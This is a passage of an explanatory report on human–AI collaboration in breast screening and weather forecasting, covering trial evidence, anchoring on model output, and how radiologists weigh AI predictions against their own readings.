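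The new method gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in the AI group or the control group, given the model's tag and the pair of radiologists reading them. Before this adjustment, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of about 8%. The adjustment more than doubled that difference. The AI group's recall rate was higher than the control group's before the adjustment, at 44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000, and slightly lower after it.

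The direction of the correction for detection makes sense, since the control group had more cancers to find. The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, where the method should have shown no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. The method also cannot correct for unrecorded factors that influenced a radiologist's choice. PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists can use such a tool in routine work without a jump in recalls. It is weaker evidence than MASAI for the size of the gain, even though it included four times as many women.

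More than half of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, the early abnormality that CAD also found more often. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern here than in MASAI, where sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

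### Letting the model clear normal mammograms

In PRAIM, radiologists still read the mammograms that the model had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the radiologists had skipped those mammograms. The model alone would have cleared 56.7% of all mammograms. The gain in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group instead of 2.5% lower.

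In the AI group, the model tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with these mammograms and found 20 cancers. Clearing the mammograms automatically would have spared about 95 women a recall for each cancer missed. That ratio is favourable compared with many screening decisions, but 20 is a minimum because it excludes cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed. The researchers could count those only after following the women for two or three years.

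Automatic clearing would also reduce reading time by less than it reduces the number of readings, because radiologists already read the mammograms tagged as normal more quickly. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others. At those speeds, clearing the 59% of mammograms that the model tagged as normal in the AI group would save about 46% of the reading time. The same probably applies to triage in MASAI, which mostly removed second readings of mammograms that looked unremarkable.

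Other studies also suggest that a model could take over both first readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the study's test for non-inferiority. AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. In a Norwegian test on 30,724 past examinations with a three-dimensional form of mammography, researchers estimated that triage could remove about 70% of human readings and miss 2.7% of the cancers that the programme had found (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). At that rate, a programme that now finds 600 cancers in 100,000 women would miss about 16 of them.

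Radiologists might also read differently if almost every mammogram they opened was suspicious. They might call back more women because they expect to find cancer, or they might read more carefully because they have fewer mammograms to get through.

Doctors have accepted fully autonomous AI in at least one other kind of image reading. In a 2018 trial with 900 people with diabetes, an AI system checked photographs of the retina for damage with no specialist reviewing its results. Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration.

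Dividing work by the model's confidence can improve results as well as save labour. In an earlier test on past mammograms that Eisemann and colleagues cite, letting the model decide high-confidence cases and radiologists decide the rest gave better results than either alone. But in a screening programme, a mistake on a cleared mammogram may stay hidden for years. Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared mammograms as a safeguard, although a small sample would contain hardly any cancers. If one in 5,000 cleared mammograms had a cancer that a radiologist could see, a sample of 10,000 would turn up about two.

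### The UK trial

The UK's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) compares two of these arrangements against double reading. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a planned total of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, though news coverage has put the number of women at 700,000. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*.

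One group of women gets the standard two human readers. In the second group, one person reads the mammogram, and the AI replaces the second reader by checking for cancers the first may have missed. In the third group, the AI reads first. One person then reads the mammograms it rates low-risk and two people read those it rates high-risk, and all readers can see the AI's rating. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration. At least one person looks at every mammogram in all three groups, so the trial does not test automatic clearing.

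The trial assigns whole clinic days to one of the three arrangements at random, so radiologists cannot choose the AI for the easy cases, which was the problem in PRAIM. It also randomly assigns each centre one approved AI tool. If the AI cannot read a mammogram, for example because of a breast implant, two people read it, but the woman still counts towards her original group. The results will therefore show how each arrangement performs in practice, including when the AI fails.

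The researchers consider one extra cancer found per 1,000 women worthwhile, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, that would mean 220 more cancers found and at most 440 more recalls. They will also count arbitrations, which would show whether a model that saves readings creates work later. The first full analysis will come before the interval cancer figures, which will take at least three years because the UK screens women every three years.

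In countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI cannot replace a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, radiologists reading alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. A US trial at six regional health systems aims to randomise 400,000 screening mammograms to be read by a radiologist with or without AI, according to UC San Diego, one of the participants. In these countries, AI could improve radiologists' readings or make them faster, but it can reduce the number of readings only by clearing some mammograms without a radiologist.

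### Routine weather forecasts

Weather services hand over routine cases more readily. A computer usually produces the temperature and chance of rain that a phone app shows for a town. It takes the output of one or more models, corrects it for past errors and publishes it without a forecaster checking the numbers. The UK's Met Office produces forecasts for thousands of places this way. The US National Weather Service starts its forecast maps from the National Blend of Models, an automated combination of many models, and forecasters at local offices edit the maps where they see a reason to, much as a radiologist edits a drafted report.

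Forecasters can then spend more time on dangerous weather. They follow developing storms, issue warnings and explain the risks to emergency managers, who decide whether to close roads or open shelters. They still write the official hurricane forecasts themselves.

Automation suits routine forecasts because mistakes usually do little harm and come to light quickly. If the forecast for a calm day is two degrees too warm, few people suffer and the weather service knows by evening. Many automatic forecasts never replaced a human one, because no staff could write hourly forecasts for thousands of towns. It is therefore hard to say how much work automation has taken from forecasters, whereas a screening programme can count its readings to measure the change in workload.

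A model may make a dangerous case look routine. In 2025, for example, the European centre's uncorrected AI model badly underestimated wind speeds in rapidly intensifying storms. A weather service that used those wind speeds to decide which storms needed a forecaster's attention would have overlooked some of the worst ones. Forecasters therefore have to watch observations and other models even when the automatic forecast looks harmless.

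### Has AI replaced the experts?

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later, Knowable Magazine concluded that he was wrong about jobs but right that AI would match or exceed radiologists' performance. The profession is still growing, and the magazine cites a projection that it will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

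The five-year prediction failed. But the projection is weak evidence about the future, because the projected growth is less than 1% a year and nobody can know what the models of the 2040s will do. The profession's growth also doesn't prove that AI hasn't reduced the number of jobs, since hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without it.

The UK figures suggest that employment has held up because demand is growing so fast that a hospital can remove many readings and still need every radiologist it has. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that the breast radiology workforce has grown by an average of only 2% in the past five years and that more than a fifth of it is due to retire by 2030. The number of women invited for breast screening rose by 10% in a single year, to 2.75 million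 in 2024/25. Fiona Gilbert, one of EDITH's leaders, told NDTV that imaging examinations of all kinds are increasing by about 8% a year.

In the MASAI trial, using AI avoided roughly 47,000 of the 106,000 or so readings that standard double reading of the AI group would have taken. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the breast screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region cut its reading workload by 33.5% after it began using AI routinely. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, and recalls fell by about a fifth. These figures compare the periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes in the programme may explain part of the difference.

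NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports about 2.1 million screens a year, or 4.2 million readings at two readings each. A similar 44% reduction in the UK would remove over 1.8 million of these readings. That is a year's reading for about 190 people at the Dutch minimum of 10,000 mammograms each, or about 620 people at the Norwegian median of 3,000. NHS England's claim that AI could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists" is therefore plausible if only readings are counted. It overstates the staff time saved, because these people also do biopsies, assess recalled women and attend consensus meetings, and because the readings that AI removes are the quick ones.

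So far, AI is thus not replacing radiologists as a profession, but it is replacing the second reader of low-risk mammograms. While radiologists are scarce, hospitals are likely to use the time saved to shorten waiting lists. Services with enough staff could instead leave posts empty as people retire, which would shrink the profession without layoffs.

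## Choosing when the expert sees the model's output

A radiologist or forecaster can see a model's output at one of three points. It can appear first, for the expert to check, or alongside the images or observations while the expert works. It can also appear only after the expert has recorded a view, which the expert may then revise. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that developers had validated most commercial products for use during the radiologist's own reading or after it, and that no product was yet licensed to read first and leave the radiologist only to check the result.

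Experts can end up seeing the model's output first without anyone planning it. Eisemann and colleagues report that the software in Germany's PRAIM study had a tab listing only the mammograms that the model had tagged as normal. Radiologists who used that tab knew the model's result before they opened an image.

### Anchoring and how to measure it

The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the judgement one starts from. Radiologists anchored on each other's reports long before AI. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, gives an example in which a radiologist interpreted a 43-year-old woman's breast calcifications as benign in 2015. Five years later a different radiologist saw that they had slowly increased in number and looked suspicious, and a biopsy found ductal carcinoma in situ. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a review of veterinary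 imaging, repeats older advice to read previous reports only after interpreting the new images. Hiding a model's output until the radiologist has recorded a view applies the same rule to AI.

An expert who is less accurate than the model is usually right to move towards the model's output. But an anchored expert also moves towards it when the model is wrong.

A recorded first view makes the size of that move measurable. Researchers often use the "weight of advice":

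weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 20%, sees that the model puts it at 80%, and settles on 50%. The radiologist moved 30 of the 60 points between the two estimates, so the weight given to the model is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the radiologist ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the radiologist adopted its estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 in an experiment on pathology, the study of tissue samples. Participants gave the model more weight under time pressure. Without the first estimate, a final answer of 50% could mean that the model moved the radiologist by 30 points or not at all.

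This affects how hospitals monitor their staff. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from a model that is only 95% accurate, "we go talk to that rad". That radiologist accepts at least four wrong results in every hundred. But the agreement rate does not show whether the model caused those errors or the radiologist would have made them anyway.

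Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI. In one version of the experiment, the radiologists read the same X-rays both ways at least two weeks apart, to limit what they remembered. In another, they always gave their unaided answer first. The researchers found no evidence that order affected the quality of the diagnoses, although the radiologists got faster as they became used to the software.

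### The experiment with veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two of the orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the model's output alongside the image. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the output and could change their answers. The output was a confidence level for each finding, with a red triangle if it was 60% or higher.

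Radiologists who saw the model's output alongside the image agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered before seeing it. Both figures are high mainly because most findings were absent, which was easy to agree on. When the model flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the output alongside the image marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

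The red triangle allows a more precise test. Findings with a confidence just above 60% had a triangle and those just below did not, though the two sets should be almost equally likely to be real. Radiologists who saw the output from the start marked 20% of findings just below 60% and 48% of those just above. For radiologists who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. This second group hardly changed their answers after seeing the triangles, so their 15-point increase probably reflects real differences between the findings. The first group's increase was 13 points larger, which is a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

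On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, Fogliato and colleagues found that the extra agreement went with higher accuracy when the model was right and lower accuracy when it was wrong. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. When the model was right, radiologists who saw its output from the start were 96% accurate, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When it was wrong, accuracy was 62% for the first group and 66% for the second. Over all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%, and the model alone scored 94%.

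Radiologists who answered before seeing the model's output anchored on their own answers instead. The eight radiologists in that group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they kept about 95% of the answers that differed from the model's. That protected them from the model's mistakes but also kept them from using most of its good advice. They found the output useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

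The effect of order was also smaller for urgent findings. When a flagged finding needed immediate care, radiologists marked it 67% of the time with the output alongside and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating.

With only 19 participants, the experiment could not detect small differences in accuracy. The radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers deliberately chose X-rays that experts disagreed about. They counted a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel of radiologists had reported it, so some answers scored as wrong may have been correct.

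### Newer experiments disagree

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found a clearer advantage for answering first. Physicians who made an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were more accurate, better calibrated and better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the advice together with the patient's information. The researchers attribute this to physicians studying the patient's information more thoroughly and engaging more with the AI's reasoning. However, the physicians had to think aloud during the experiment, which may have made them consider the advice more carefully than they would in a busy clinic.

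*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found a small difference in the other direction. Seventy physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first, so the overall result is inconclusive. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

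The AI's accuracy may explain this. The AI alone scored close to 90%, and physicians without it scored 75%, so physicians who anchored on its answer were usually anchoring on a better one. In the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's advice and fell in 12. The researchers could not make the same count for the other group, because those physicians had no earlier answers to compare.

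Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's answers could anchor the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of a sample of 29 cases. The figure was 3% when the AI went first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. The simplest fix is to run the AI on the case alone and hide its result until the physician has answered. The problem does not arise with a mammography model that receives only the images.

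*The Devil's Advocate*, a 2025 experiment, suggests that the best time to show experts the AI's output depends on the difficulty of the case. Thirty experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Answering before seeing the AI's output helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on hard ones. The researchers think that experts who have committed to an answer resist a correction that threatens their professional standing. Seeing the output from the start reduced that resistance, but physicians risked accepting it uncritically in simple cases.

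None of these experiments involved screening mammograms, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, from March 2026, notes that direct evidence from breast imaging is still limited. So a screening programme cannot assume that either order will make its radiologists more accurate. It has a stronger reason to have them record their view before seeing the model's output if it needs to measure the model's influence or keep two readers independent.

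### Two readers who see the same output

Double reading works because the second radiologist catches cancers that the first one misses. Suppose each misses 20% of cancers. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always miss the same cancers, together they miss 20%, and the second radiologist finds nothing new. Real pairs fall between these extremes because some cancers are hard for anyone to see.

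Showing both radiologists the same output can make them miss more cancers as a pair, even if it makes each of them more accurate. Suppose that without the model each radiologist misses 20% of cancers, independently of the other, so both miss 4%. The model also misses 20%. When it marks a cancer, each radiologist misses it only 5% of the time, but when it leaves one unmarked, each misses it half the time. Each radiologist now misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14% of cancers, but both miss 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 25%, or 5.2%. In a programme with 1,000 cancers, the pair would miss 52 instead of 40, but a test of individual radiologists would show only the improvement.

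Some evidence supports both parts of this mechanism. In the veterinary experiment, the radiologists who saw the output from the start agreed with each other more than those who answered first (0.55 versus 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed radiologists mammograms that already had marks from a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI model. The second readers missed the cancer in 13 of 316 readings (4%) when the first reader had marked it, and in 32 of 52 (62%) when the first reader had missed it. They also kept 201 of the first reader's 394 false alarms, but raised only 55 new ones in 998 readings of healthy breasts that the first reader had left unmarked.

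These gaps exaggerate the effect of the marks, because a cancer that one reader overlooks is probably faint, and a shadow that one reader mistakes for cancer may also mislead another. The radiologists also anchored less on the model than on their colleagues. They were about twice as likely to correct an equally wrong first reading if it came from the AI. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or a model raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. If readers have to see an earlier opinion, the software should at least label its source.

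In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence that sharing a model does not always make people's errors more alike. They had medical novices diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, then simulated panels in which a third person settled any disagreement between the first two. Without AI, the panels were 6 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. When the novices had used AI during the diagnoses, the gap was 2 points. The novices had rejected about two-thirds of the model's wrong predictions, which probably kept its mistakes from spreading to everyone.

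Experienced radiologists may behave differently from novices, though. Novices who had AI only while making diagnoses, and not in training, also missed more cancers than those without it. Their accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms, which doesn't make up for the missed cancers if the purpose of a second reading is to catch them.

A programme can keep the readings separate by showing the model's output to only one radiologist, or by hiding it until both have recorded their scores. The output can then serve as a third opinion at the arbitration meeting. If the model replaces the second reader, the remaining radiologist should record a score before seeing the model's. Otherwise the two readings may give the programme little more information than one would.

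### Snellman's warning to forecasters

Weather forecasters had this argument in the 1970s, when the US National Weather Service began sending its offices automated local forecasts. A statistical method called Model Output Statistics (MOS) derived these forecasts from the output of physics-based models. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned that forecasters could come to work, accept the automated forecast, put it into words and go home without using their knowledge of the atmosphere. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was growing slowly.

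Snellman, who was chief of scientific services for the agency's Western Region, blamed incentives as well as convenience. Forecasters who departed from the guidance usually faced criticism if they were wrong but seldom got praise if they were right. He also doubted that someone who accepted the guidance every day could suddenly do better in a crisis, comparing this to asking an athlete to win a close game without ever practising. He quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that forecasters no longer met each day to discuss the weather maps.

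His region had started scoring its offices against MOS in December 1975 and sending them weekly rankings. That winter its forecasters issued their best rain probabilities yet and increased their lead over MOS. They also correctly forecast 28% of the occasions when cloud at airports was below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for MOS. This shows that forecasters could still improve on the guidance of the time. It is weaker evidence for his diagnosis, because the region had no comparison group and the rankings may have made people try harder. Snellman admitted that he needed more data before he could blame over-reliance for an earlier decline in Chicago's forecasts.

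Snellman reports and rejects the opposing view, that forecasters were not significantly improving on MOS rain forecasts for 24 and 36 hours ahead and "should use their energies elsewhere". Even in 1977, though, he accepted that automation had produced the great gains in forecast quality since the late 1950s. The argument against him has become stronger as guidance has improved. The leading consensus aids now match NHC's official track forecasts, so a forecaster who spent half an hour working out a track by hand would probably produce a worse one and have less time for the watches and warnings.

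Forecasters can study satellite images, radar and surface reports before they open the guidance, without making a whole forecast by hand. This lets them notice when a model has started from the wrong conditions. NHC's timetable already requires some of this, because the forecaster has to settle the storm's current position and strength before the new guidance arrives. The resulting view is not fully independent, since the forecaster knows the last official forecast, issued six hours earlier. Snellman's argument supports keeping this step and discussing the observations with colleagues, but not redoing calculations that computers do better.

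### What it costs to answer first

Recording a view before seeing the model's output may add little time when the task is short. Fogliato and colleagues found that the average time per X-ray was almost the same, about 190 seconds, whether or not readers recorded a view first, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took ten and a half minutes when participants saw the AI's output first. Answering before seeing it added 57 seconds per case, or 92 seconds excluding participants who had not followed the instructions, an increase of 9% to 15%.

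Delaying the model's output loses much more time when the model also drafts the report. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported spending an average of 26 minutes on a CT scan without AI and 13 minutes with a draft they could copy and edit. Writing a full report before opening the draft would lose all of the 13 minutes saved per scan, or about an hour and three-quarters over eight scans. Noting only the main conclusions first should preserve much of that saving.

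Radiologists already enter a score for each screening mammogram, which can serve as their first view, so only the second look takes extra time. Spending ten seconds checking the model's output after each of 200,000 readings would take about 556 hours. If the software interrupted radiologists only for the 1% of readings where it strongly disagreed, and each second look took a minute, the total would be about 33 hours. PRAIM's "safety net" worked this way, and radiologists changed their minds after its warnings far more often than the veterinary radiologists did after seeing the model's output. Rare warnings about serious findings may be harder to dismiss than a long list of minor disagreements.

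Deadlines can leave no time to withhold the model's output until the expert has answered. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for emergency decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, under a countdown clock. In 103 of 306 decisions for which the AI had a correct recommendation, the clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared. Software that withholds a warning until the expert has answered could similarly lose a third of its value, so an alert about bleeding in the brain should appear at once.

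While waiting 15 minutes or so for the model's guidance, a hurricane forecaster could take one minute to note whether the storm seems likely to strengthen over the next day. This wouldn't delay anything, whereas a long exercise after the guidance arrives would take up too much of the limited time the forecaster has to work with it.

Hospitals that don't have time for radiologists to record their own reading before seeing the model's output in every case could ask them to do so in a random 5%. A radiologist who reads 3,000 mammograms a year would do this for 150 of them. That is enough to notice if the model is changing many recall decisions, but the sample would contain only about one cancer. To learn whether the model leads radiologists to miss cancers, hospitals would have to pool their samples over several years. Having radiologists read first in every case is easiest to justify when the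 model is new, when the radiologists are in training, or when a programme relies on two independent readings.

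## Combining the model's output with the expert's own evidence

An expert who has formed a view and then sees the model's output has to combine the two. How much the expert should change their view depends on how accurate each is and on how much the model's output repeats what the expert already knew, which is easy to miss. For example, when the same shadow on an X-ray can cause both a radiologist and a model to make the same error, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

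Radiologists usually weigh the model's output and their own reading in their heads. Hurricane forecasters also use judgement, but their consensus aids already combine several models' forecasts.

### Two rules for combining evidence

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, the right method is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

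odds after seeing the output = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the output is among patients with the disease than among those without it. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the model's output is six times as common among patients with pneumonia, the new odds are 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance.

This calculation is correct only if the output is independent of the radiologist's own evidence. If the shadow that raised the model's score already contributed to the radiologist's 20% estimate, the ratio should come only from patients whose X-rays look equally suspicious to the radiologist. Among those patients, the output might be just 1.5 times as common in people with pneumonia. The new odds would then be 1.5 to 4, a probability of 27%.

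For a quantity such as a storm's position, the expert can average the two forecasts, and the question is how much weight each should get. Suppose a forecaster and a model both predict how far north a hurricane will be in two days. The forecaster's typical error is 60 nautical miles and the model's is 50, and neither leans consistently to one side. ("Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error.) Their errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together. If e is the forecaster's error, m is the model's and r is the correlation, the best weight on the forecaster is:

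w = (m² − r·e·m) / (e² + m² − 2·r·e·m)

In this case r·e·m is 2,400, so the weight is (2,500 − 2,400) / (3,600 + 2,500 − 4,800), or about 8%. The error of the combined forecast comes from a second formula:

combined error² = w²·e² + (1 − w)²·m² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·e·m

With the best weight, the combined error is 49.9 miles, hardly better than the model's 50. A forecaster who assumes that the errors are independent sets r to 0 and gets a weight of 41%. The formula then gives an expected error of 38 miles, but the real error is 51, slightly worse than the model's alone.

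The table shows how the result depends on the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the forecaster | Error with the best weight | Error with a 41% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 38 miles | 38 miles |
| 0.5 | 32% | 47 miles | 47 miles |
| 0.8 | 8% | 50 miles | 51 miles |
| 0.9 | 0% | 50 miles | 53 miles |

At a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence does little harm to the forecast but still makes the forecaster overconfident. Above about 0.7, the forecaster would do better to adopt the model's forecast unchanged. High correlations are plausible because forecasters and models rely on many of the same observations, and forecasters have usually seen the model's earlier runs.

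### What radiologists did with a model's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well radiologists combine a model's output with their own evidence. The August 2026 version of their paper gives the fullest account of the experiment. The researchers recruited most of their 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. They saw each X-ray by itself, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

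The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image to give a probability for each of several possible findings. The clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, was contextual information, meaning evidence that the expert has and the model lacks. For example, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if there is no cough.

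The experiment had three versions, each with different radiologists. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions over several months. The other 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without AI and then with it. For each finding, radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

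Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to judge every case. They counted a finding as present if the panel's probability estimates averaged above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with this panel. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

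The model agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the model's shrank by 18%. But their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took 4% longer.

Clinical history did help, reducing radiologists' average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. That distance was 22 percentage points (counting the verdict as 0% or 100%), so the gain was less than one point. The panel had also seen the history when it judged the cases, which may have favoured radiologists who had it. The researchers got similar results when they defined the correct answer in several other ways.

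AI assistance made little difference on average because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists improved when the model predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, and got worse when they had been confident that nothing was there. Someone who followed Bayes' rule correctly would not lose accuracy on average from seeing more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the model's predictions with their own evidence incorrectly.

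### Measuring the two mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues looked for two mistakes. One is automation neglect, giving a model's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. (Its opposite is automation bias.) The other is treating the model's prediction as independent of one's own reading. They described each radiologist's final answer with a more flexible form of Bayes' rule:

odds with AI = (likelihood ratio)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

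If a radiologist combines the evidence correctly, b and d both equal 1 and the likelihood ratio allows for the overlap. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the model.

To estimate b and d, the researchers used the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI. The assessments without AI gave each radiologist's own odds. To measure how much the AI's prediction added, the researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from both the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. They then divided the resulting odds by the radiologist's own odds to get a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap. For a radiologist who ignores the overlap, they instead compared the AI's prediction with how common the finding was among all the patients.

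A radiologist's answer may also vary at random between readings of the same X-ray. This noise can distort the estimates, so the researchers used other radiologists' readings of that X-ray to correct for it. They then checked which version of the likelihood ratio best explained the answers radiologists gave with AI.

The version that ignored the overlap fitted the data far better. In it, radiologists gave the model's evidence much less weight (b = 0.26) than their own (d = 0.88). Distrust was probably not the reason, since only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate.

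In the pneumonia example, the correct answer was 27% and the answer that ignored the overlap was 60%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would give 6^0.26 × 0.25^0.88, odds of 0.47, or 32%. Giving the model too little weight partly cancels the error from ignoring the overlap. If a hospital only told its radiologists to trust the model more, their answers could move towards 60% and get worse. The radiologists would also need to learn when the model's output repeats evidence they have already seen.

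Ignoring the overlap can even lead a radiologist to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance of a finding that 15% of patients have. By itself, that prediction is a reason for more concern. But if the X-ray looks very suspicious and the model usually gives such images 70%, a prediction of 30% is reassuring. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

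In about 23% of assessments, ignoring the overlap should move the radiologist the wrong way, and seeing the AI's prediction took radiologists 4.2 points further from the panel's verdict. In another 25%, ignoring the overlap should move them the right way but not too far, and they came 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52%, it could move them in either direction, and they ended up 3.2 points further away. Weighted by their shares, these changes nearly cancel out, which matches the average result.

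The researchers also considered fear of being sued, which cannot fully explain the pattern. A radiologist worried about liability might always report the higher of the two probabilities, but radiologists lowered their probabilities when the model gave a finding a very low probability.

The researchers pre-registered the experiment, publishing their plans in advance, but did not pre-register their method for estimating the two mistakes. The choice of statistical tool seems to matter little, since Agarwal and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a different machine-learning method in the November 2025 version, a working paper that was not peer reviewed.

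### Why the researchers would separate radiologists and AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists alone, the AI alone and radiologists with AI across the range of the AI's predictions. When the model was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists using it were. When the model was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than it was, and they did better without seeing its prediction.

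The researchers then calculated the cheapest way to assign the cases. They counted $10 for each radiologist's reading, roughly what they had paid. Based on the radiologists' recommendations, they treated a false alarm as half as costly as a missed finding. They varied the dollar cost of a miss because nobody knows the right figure. They emphasise the results for cloudy areas in the lungs.

If a missed finding cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. As the cost rose, radiologists would take on more cases, but their share would level off at 51%, and they would read most of those without AI. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, the most accurate assignment of cases led to fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 per case.

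These results come directly from the radiologists' answers, so they hold even if the two-mistakes explanation is wrong. But the researchers calculated them from existing data rather than testing the arrangement on new cases. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the X-rays on which the AI was uncertain might read them differently. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, while a real chest X-ray may show several. If the AI is confident about the lungs but uncertain about the heart, a radiologist still has to read the image.

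The conclusion would change if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, because radiologists working with AI would then handle many more cases. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would reach the same decision and paying for the reading would gain nothing. Better training could therefore be an alternative to separating radiologists and AI, but the experiment did not test any training.

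### How far the results apply outside the experiment

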